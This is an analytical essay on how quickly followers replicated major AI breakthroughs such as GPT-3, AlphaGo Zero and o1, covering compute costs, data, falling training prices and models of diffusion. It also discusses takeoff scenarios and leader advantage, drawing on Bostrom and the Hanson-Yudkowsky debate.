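Doubts of this kind don't last long once the evidence is public. In *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, the independent writer Gwern recalls that half a year after GPT-3 appeared, researchers were already claiming to have predicted it, and that two years after its release, people found it boringly obvious that bigger models would do better. Lack of conviction is therefore a good explanation for why a company hesitated in 2020, but not for why one still had no such model in 2022. It explains even less about o1, because every major laboratory was already studying how to use more computation per answer.

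Missing know-how can hold back even a rich company, as the weaker of Microsoft's two ImageNet teams found in 2013.

Cottier's summary for Rethink Priorities estimates how far money can make up for inexperience in replicating GPT-3. With about $2 million for computing (90% interval $0.5 million to $5 million), a group would need the talent and hardware of one of the top three to seven AI laboratories. With about $10 million ($3 million to $30 million), it could afford more failed runs and less efficient training, and would need only about four people with two years' combined full-time experience of training language models with at least a billion parameters. On these figures, the less experienced group pays roughly five times as much for the same model. The estimate comes from a deliberately simple model of how skill affects costs, and the two intervals overlap.

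Some groups also had good reasons not to replicate a system. Microsoft is the clearest case. It had the chips, but as OpenAI's partner it had less need for a rival model.

Most other organisations could pay to use GPT-3 instead of training their own model. Rethink Priorities estimates that generating 150 million English words through OpenAI's interface costs $4,000, while running BLOOM independently would cost $240 in computing for the same amount of text. At those prices, an organisation would have to generate about 68 billion words before the savings covered a $1.7 million training run like Meta's. A company that could easily afford to train its own model might therefore still decide that it wasn't worth it.

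Late publication also hides who had the resources. Going by announcements alone, DeepMind seems to have needed more than 18 months to match GPT-3, and Anthropic, which may have matched it privately, doesn't appear at all.

A delay by the discoverer shortens the measured lag, because the count starts later. A follower's head start also shortens it. DeepMind's lag after GPT-3 and DeepSeek's after o1 both leave out months of earlier work, which makes the resources seem easier to assemble than they were.

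### Borrowed chips and cheaper methods

Under other explanations, followers matched a result without having the resources that the original system needed, which makes those resources look more widely shared than they were.

Leela Zero's volunteers are the most striking example of pooled computing power. Their gaming cards were widespread, but the project's success shows only that hundreds of people together had enough computing power, not that hundreds of groups each did. Pooling was also inefficient. Wu conservatively estimates that KataGo used at most a tenth of the computation that Leela Zero did.

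When computing power was donated, the donor held the resources. The French state provided the supercomputer time for BLOOM, so the model is evidence of the state's resources and little evidence of what the participating universities could have done alone. Similarly, GPT-NeoX-20B is mainly evidence of the resources of CoreWeave, which donated the computing power.

Distilled models can be even more misleading about who held the resources. The best of the small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 came within two percentage points of the AIME score that OpenAI had announced for o1. A university could afford to distil a similar model by starting from a downloaded base model, but the score would come largely from computing power that DeepSeek and the base model's developer had paid for. Neither distilling a model nor downloading published weights, which takes even fewer resources, is evidence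 that the university could have trained a reasoning model from scratch.

Methods can also come to need less compute while others are trying to replicate a result. KataGo, using at most 28 GPUs, matched ELF OpenGo 20 months after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. If KataGo had needed as much GPU time as Facebook's ELF OpenGo, training it on 28 GPUs would have taken about 2.6 years. KataGo's lag therefore shows that a small group had enough hardware for the methods of 2019, not for those of 2017.

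Taken together, these effects suggest that the true gap between rich and poor groups was wider than the lags imply. Large companies were often late for reasons unrelated to chips, so their lags overstate how long they needed. Poor groups often had help from donors, volunteers or better methods, so their lags understate how far they were from being able to do the work alone. Both errors make the measured gap smaller. (Know-how is the main exception, since inexperience can slow a poor group even when it has enough hardware.)

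### Data and computing power

A lag mostly reflects whichever resource was hardest to get, so a single figure can hide a large difference between data and computing power.

The graphics cards and labelled photographs used for AlexNet were both widely available. Gaming had made powerful graphics cards cheap. The labelled photographs were expensive to produce, and were available only because the contest's organisers paid people to label them and then released the collection for free. If a company had made the same collection and kept it private, the lag could have been much longer, even with the hardware on sale.

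In Go, the barrier to replication moved from data to computing power. AlphaGo Zero no longer needed human games, but the extra computing power for self-play made it harder to match than AlphaGo.

GPT-3 is the clearest case of data being more widely available than computing power. EleutherAI could assemble the Pile without funding but couldn't get enough GPUs for a full-sized model. Judging by the data alone, one would have expected dozens of groups to match GPT-3 quickly.

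But open data isn't always as good as private data. DeepMind trained Gopher on a collection that included about 2.1 terabytes of books, roughly 20 times the amount in the Pile. This may be one reason Gopher performed better than models trained on the Pile, though DeepMind also used more compute.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argued that data was not yet limiting general-purpose models, but that a developer could gain a considerable advantage if it controlled much of the best data. It cited a forecast that high-quality text could run out by 2026. Reasoning models have since made training environments and problems with checkable answers valuable, and developers often keep these private or pay heavily for them. Data may therefore explain more of the delay in replication in future than it did after GPT-3.

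### The access effect and the performance effect

Late matches are hard to interpret because the price of matching keeps falling. Pilz and colleagues describe this with two functions. If a developer spends i dollars on computing for training, the performance p of the resulting model is

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

The inner function, fₕ, converts dollars into arithmetic operations and depends on the price and speed of chips. The outer function, fₐ, converts operations into performance and depends on the training method. Both improve over time. The model assumes the developer has enough data.

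Improvement lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more groups can afford it (the access effect). It also lets a given budget buy a better model, so groups that could already afford the old level can exceed it (the performance effect).

GPT-3 illustrates both effects. Meta's final training run cost about a seventh as much as OpenAI's for a model with similar average scores, which is the access effect. The performance effect is that $12 million in 2022 would have bought as much as about $85 million in 2020, if the same sevenfold saving applied to larger models.

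In another example from Pilz and colleagues, training a program to classify ImageNet photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Two longer-term trends roughly account for the fall. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, which gives a factor of four over this period. Better methods halved the required computation every nine months, which gives a factor of about 40. Together they would cut the cost by a factor of about 160, and the actual factor was at least 200.

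Pilz and colleagues imagine three kinds of developer to show how a new ability spreads. Large investors in computing power reach it first, companies with moderate budgets follow once the cost has fallen far enough, and individuals and academic groups come last. This happens even if they all understand the method from the start. Go followed this pattern after 2017. Facebook came first with 2,000 GPUs, KataGo followed with fewer than 30, and a few people later reached a strong amateur level with a single GPU. For the same reason, if a small group matches a breakthrough two years later, that is poor evidence about what small groups had when the breakthrough happened.

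Pilz and colleagues doubt their basic model's assumption that every developer benefits equally from better methods. They point out that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) likewise argues that smaller developers could catch up much more slowly if the leading companies keep their improvements secret. It predicts that they will still catch up eventually, as long as some progress is shared.

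Small developers may also gain less from methods that everyone knows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the savings from better training methods depend on scale, so developers with more compute have gained more from them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the evidence for this conclusive. In the extreme version it describes, a better algorithm improves a model only if the developer has enough training compute to use it. The question may be less settled. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress across many models but leaves this point to future work, because too few leading models had been trained with very different amounts of compute. If the finding holds, the access effect is weaker for poor groups than the average fall in cost suggests.

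### When a smaller budget is enough

A simple formula turns falling costs into a waiting time. Suppose a system first costs C, and the cost falls continuously at a rate g per year. After t years it is C × e^(−gt). A group with a smaller budget B can afford the system when this equals B, which happens after

t = ln(C/B) / g

For GPT-3, the cost fell from $12 million to $1.7 million in two years, so g = ln(12/1.7) / 2, or about 0.98 per year. At that rate, the cost falls by about 62% a year and halves every eight and a half months. For a group with $200,000, C/B is 60, and the wait is ln(60) / 0.98, or about 4.2 years from the May 2020 paper. The group could therefore have afforded the final training run in about August 2024. Each tenfold reduction in budget adds about 2.4 years to the wait.

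Reversing the formula gives an estimate of how much money a follower needed when it caught up. AI21 Labs finished Jurassic-1-Jumbo about 13 months after the GPT-3 paper, when the cost of matching GPT-3 would have fallen to about $4.2 million. This fits the few million dollars the company seems to have spent. Its success shows that it had roughly $4 million of computing in 2021, but not that it could have paid $12 million in 2020.

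A trend drawn through two points is very weak evidence, because a curve of this kind will pass exactly through any two costs. It gives no sign of whether the cost fell steadily, dropped all at once or will keep falling. Other sources at least allow a rough check on the rate:

| Evidence | Fall in cost | Rate g per year | Wait from $12 million to $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and OPT-175B | $12 million to $1.7 million in 2 years | 0.98 | 4.2 years |
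| Training to GPT-2's level | $43,000 to $73 in 7 years | 0.91 | 4.5 years |
| ImageNet classification at 93% accuracy | $1,000 to $5 in 4 years | 1.32 | 3.1 years |
| Cheaper chips alone | Half every 2 years | 0.35 | 11.8 years |

The GPT-2 figures come from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026). They agree well with the rate for GPT-3, but they are only two data points, and GPT-2 has less than a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3. The last row shows what would happen if training methods and software stopped improving.

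The starting costs are also uncertain. The wait is 8.3 years with the ends of Cottier's 90% intervals that give the slowest fall, and 3.3 years with the ends that give the fastest.

Part of the saving also can't be repeated. Meta ran its chips at 47% of their top speed, about 2.2 times the share OpenAI had reached. Since the limit is 100%, better chip use can contribute at most another factor of about 2.1. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* similarly finds that, in a benchmark based on training GPT-2, almost all of the reduction in training time between 2024 and 2026 came from needing less arithmetic. Other improvements contributed only a factor of about 1.1, and the software was already highly optimised when the benchmark began.

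New methods can also lower the cost suddenly. The Chinchilla recipe came out 22 months after the GPT-3 paper, and with it, matching GPT-3's predicted loss would have cost about $960,000 on rented chips. If costs had kept falling at the same rate from there, a group with $200,000 would have had to wait about 3.4 years in total, instead of 4.2.

All these waits are based on the cost of the final training run alone. If the same group also had to pay for experiments and failed runs, the cost would have to fall from $49 million to $6 million, which would take about 5.2 years. The group would still need people who knew how to train the model.

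## Replication lags and the leader's advantage

Some researchers expect AI to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time, a transition they call a takeoff. Replication lags are evidence about whether one group would go through a takeoff alone. If many groups have the resources needed for a sudden jump, several may make it close together, as they did after AlexNet, but a group with nearly all of those resources may stay ahead for years.

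### The lead and the length of the takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, argues that a leader's prospects depend on how long its lead is relative to the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together, and none will get an overwhelming lead. If it lasts months or a few years, either could happen. Bostrom is concerned that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world.

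To see what leads are plausible, Bostrom looks at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union:

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
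| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

(The 36 months for the fusion bomb does not fit the years beside it. It presumably runs to the first Soviet two-stage bomb, tested in 1955.)

These gaps measure only how long the nearest rival took. Britain tested a fission bomb seven years after the United States, France 15 years after and China 19 years after. The five AI breakthroughs followed a similar pattern on a shorter scale. A well-resourced follower first matched each one after four to nine months, and some others took much longer.

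Whether the lag is four months or four years matters little if the takeoff is very fast or very slow, because both are far longer than a takeoff of a few days and far shorter than one of several decades. The exact lag matters for takeoffs in between.

Even then, two projects can go through the takeoff at the same time and end up far apart. Bostrom imagines a year-long takeoff in which the leader starts six months before its nearest rival. Each project needs nine months to reach the crossover, after which the AI system does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach superintelligence.

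| | Starts | Reaches the crossover | Finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Month 0 | Month 9 | Month 12 |
| Follower | Month 6 | Month 15 | Month 18 |

If the leader is six months ahead and the final stretch after the crossover takes three months, the leader finishes three months before the follower reaches the crossover, and could use that time to disable its competitor. For this to happen, the lead has to be longer than the final stretch, which can be much shorter than the whole takeoff. A six-month lead would not be enough if the final stretch took nine months.

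One of Bostrom's growth models shows how the gap widens. Before the crossover, outside effort doubles the system's capability every 18 months. After it, the system adds its own effort, which grows with its capability, and capability approaches infinity 18 months later, though in reality physical limits would stop it first. If a follower took the same path, always six months behind, the leader would be about 1.3 times as capable as the follower when the leader reached the crossover, 2.3 times as capable a year after the crossover, and nearly eight times as capable 17 months after it.

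Copying makes it harder to keep such a lead. Bostrom compares the follower to a cyclist who rides in the shelter of the one in front but loses it after dropping too far back. A follower with much weaker technology may be unable to use the leader's advances, much as EleutherAI could read the GPT-3 paper but lacked the chips to act on it. A rival using a different approach may also need many months to switch, even if it watches the leader closely. Google, which was working on sparse models when GPT-3 appeared, may be an example.

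Some also doubt how much a lead would be worth. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace (2014) pointed out that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which is therefore probably improving about as fast. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano added that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become 1,000 times as productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed that very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

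### Hanson and Yudkowsky on how innovations spread

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the same question in blog posts in 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself extremely quickly.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to build better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge so productive that it can take over most industries. The closest real example Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, and it used its own tools to develop more. Yet it never became radically productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need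 thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect the best competitor's lead over the rest. The lead grows when competitors have very different resources, when winning once makes it easier to win again, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks when information leaks and when competitors share standards, because they can then copy the best design. Hanson thought the transitions to farming and industry had produced smaller leads than earlier transitions mainly because information leaked more easily.

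Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added others. The most important was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. The two men agreed on much of the theory and disagreed mainly about how strong these effects would be in AI.

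DeepMind's Go programs revived the argument. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and become stronger. It had a simple design, whereas Hanson's view implied that a strong system would need many specialised parts from many companies. In about two years, Go programs had also gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human, without any AI redesigning itself. Daniel Kokotajlo later commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of this applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3 too, since a simple, standard design with a lot of computing power had beaten more specialised systems.

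Hanson had already answered an earlier version of the argument on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that a small team working in secret can sometimes greatly improve a single product, such as a Go program. But an AI able to do nearly every kind of mental work would have a scope more like that of a national economy. Nations grow steadily because they combine many small innovations, and they would suffer if they stopped sharing with others. If AI software follows the usual pattern, many teams will build the first such system together, and none will be far ahead. Hanson said a formal dataset could change his view if it showed that some kinds of AI software advance in unusually large and general steps.

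### What the historical cases support

The record favours Yudkowsky's view that a single step can be large and Hanson's view that others catch up quickly. AlexNet cut the best published error rate by about a third in one step, and 13 months later at least seven groups had matched its result.

Yudkowsky wrote that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason must be Google's TPUs, DeepMind's expertise, or both. Six months later, Facebook had a program that beat top professionals and was built without TPUs, so neither barrier kept out a rich company for long. But hardware did hold back everyone else. Yudkowsky mentioned only the four TPUs AlphaGo Zero played on, but generating its training games probably took more than a thousand.

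The later efficiency gains fit Hanson's view that progress comes from many small innovations. KataGo reduced the compute needed for training through many modest improvements, and several of the ideas came from other teams' programs.

GPT-3 is harder for Hanson to explain. It could do a wide range of tasks, yet a small team at one company built it with a fairly simple design. On Hanson's account, a system that broad should have needed many more contributors. But OpenAI soon had competitors.

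AlphaGo Master is the best evidence that one project can stay ahead. DeepMind improved it in private, and no rival showed any sign of matching it before AlphaGo retired.

These cases are weak evidence of how common large steps are, because they are famous for being large steps. Hanson's dataset would also have to include the many projects that made ordinary progress.

These lags also can't be used to test the effect that Yudkowsky considered most important, because people did the research behind all five breakthroughs. AlphaGo Zero improved by playing against itself, but it got better only at playing Go, not at designing Go programs, so it never came near Bostrom's crossover. Once AI systems do most AI research, a leader with better systems might improve them faster than its rivals can copy. But the rivals would have AI researchers too, and could close the gap sooner if those were nearly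 as good. The past lags don't show which effect would be stronger.

### Calendar lag and catch-up time

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows that a follower's calendar lag can differ from its catch-up time. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader if the leader stopped. For example, a follower that has just reached the leader's level of six months ago would not necessarily draw level in six months if the leader stopped today.

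They differ because a follower makes progress in two ways. It does its own research, and it learns from the leader's advances, which Gan calls diffusion. In the simplest version of the model, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount a to its capability each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap G. If the leader stops, the follower advances by a + δG a month. As the gap shrinks there is less left to learn from the leader, so the follower slows down. Starting from a gap G₀, it catches up after

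T = ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ

Suppose the follower's own research adds one unit a month, diffusion closes 13.28% of the gap each month, and the gap starts at 29.5 units. The follower then initially advances 1 + 3.9 = 4.9 units a month. If it has been keeping pace with the leader at that speed, it is 29.5 / 4.9, or six months, behind. But the formula gives a catch-up time of ln(4.92) / 0.1328, or 12 months.

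| Months after the leader stops | Remaining gap | Follower's progress per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.5 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 17.4 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 0 | 1.0 |

After six months, the follower has covered more than two-thirds of the distance, but the rest takes as long again.

Gan assumes both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, taking them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then calculates how much diffusion would make them consistent. The simple version of the model implies that diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's initial progress. The figure is 81% in the full model, where computing power grows and better AI speeds up research, but nobody has measured this share directly.

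It makes a large difference. The full model gives these catch-up times for followers that are all six months behind:

| Follower | Share of initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 81% | 12.0 months |
| More research of its own | 61% | 9.1 months |
| Still more | 41% | 7.6 months |
| Keeps pace by its own research alone | 0% | 6.0 months |
| Has as much computing power as the leader | 0% | 4.4 months |

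The last follower needs less than six months because it has more computing power now than the leader had at the same stage. If a leader stops, a follower that relies heavily on papers or distillation may therefore take longer to catch up than its lag in months suggests, while a rival with its own chips and ideas may take less time.

A leader that slows down without stopping can also lose much of its safety margin. In the worked example, the leader stays ahead if it advances by at least one unit a month, about a fifth of its original speed. But if it slowed to half its original speed, the gap would shrink towards 11 units, and the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to just under seven.

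Pausing can also build an overhang of unused computing power. Gan considers an agreement in which both sides stop improving their AI but keep installing chips, with computing power doubling every six months. The capability gap stays the same, but a follower that secretly broke the agreement would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it started immediately, 8.6 months if it waited a year, and 5.7 if it waited two. Each side therefore has less and less time to detect a secret advance and respond. The exact times depend on Gan's assumptions, but they shrink whenever unused computing power keeps building up.

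The replication lags for the five breakthroughs are closer to calendar lags than to catch-up times, because most of the leaders kept working while others caught up. Go after 2017 is the closest example of a catch-up time, because DeepMind retired AlphaGo. KataGo probably passed the strongest version of AlphaGo Zero by June 2020, 32 months after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. Go is still an imperfect example, because DeepMind later published AlphaZero's better method and KataGo had far less hardware than a large company would have used.

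### Which rivals withholding delays

A leader can try to stay ahead by keeping its model or method private. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Gan does not estimate what either measure would cost or whether it is feasible.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get something similar. A government agency or a well-funded competitor might steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through an intermediary or use a rival's release. If several such routes are open, blocking one may achieve little. For example, if three independent routes would each take three years on average, the first to succeed takes one year on average. Blocking one route raises that average only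 to a year and a half.

Commey focuses mainly on security and compares skilled attackers with defenders who have fewer resources. In the baseline example, attackers find a substitute for the withheld model after 1.05 years on average and defenders after 1.43. After one year, an attacker has a 61% chance of having a substitute and a defender 50%, so withholding has left a larger share of defenders than of skilled attackers without one. These rates are assumptions, and they don't show that release would be better. Casual criminals have few other ways to get such a model, so they might gain the most from its release, and a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

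The same reasoning fits the delays after GPT-3. Keeping the weights private delayed researchers much longer than it delayed DeepMind, which could train its own model, and the lack of training code slowed EleutherAI more than it slowed Meta. OpenAI's secrecy about o1 didn't hold DeepSeek back for long, though DeepSeek might have been faster still with a full description of o1.

Programming contests provide a cleaner comparison. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) studied 19 contests in which people tried to write better programs for very hard computing problems. In the earlier contests, everyone could see the best solution at any time, while later ones hid all solutions for the first two days. Over equal periods, the open phases produced about 2.3 times as many new records as the closed ones.

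Secrecy also helped whoever was already ahead. In closed data-science contests, Yin and Wang found that current record holders kept breaking records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of attempts so far. Skill may explain part of this difference, since record holders are probably better than average. But they could also improve the best solution a little at a time, while the others had to beat a solution they couldn't see.

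Yin and Wang suggest that closed AI companies have the same kind of advantage. The comparison is loose, because anyone in a programming contest can copy a winning solution for free and start changing it. A published AI method is of little use to a group that can't afford to train the model, so publishing methods mainly helps rivals that already have the chips.
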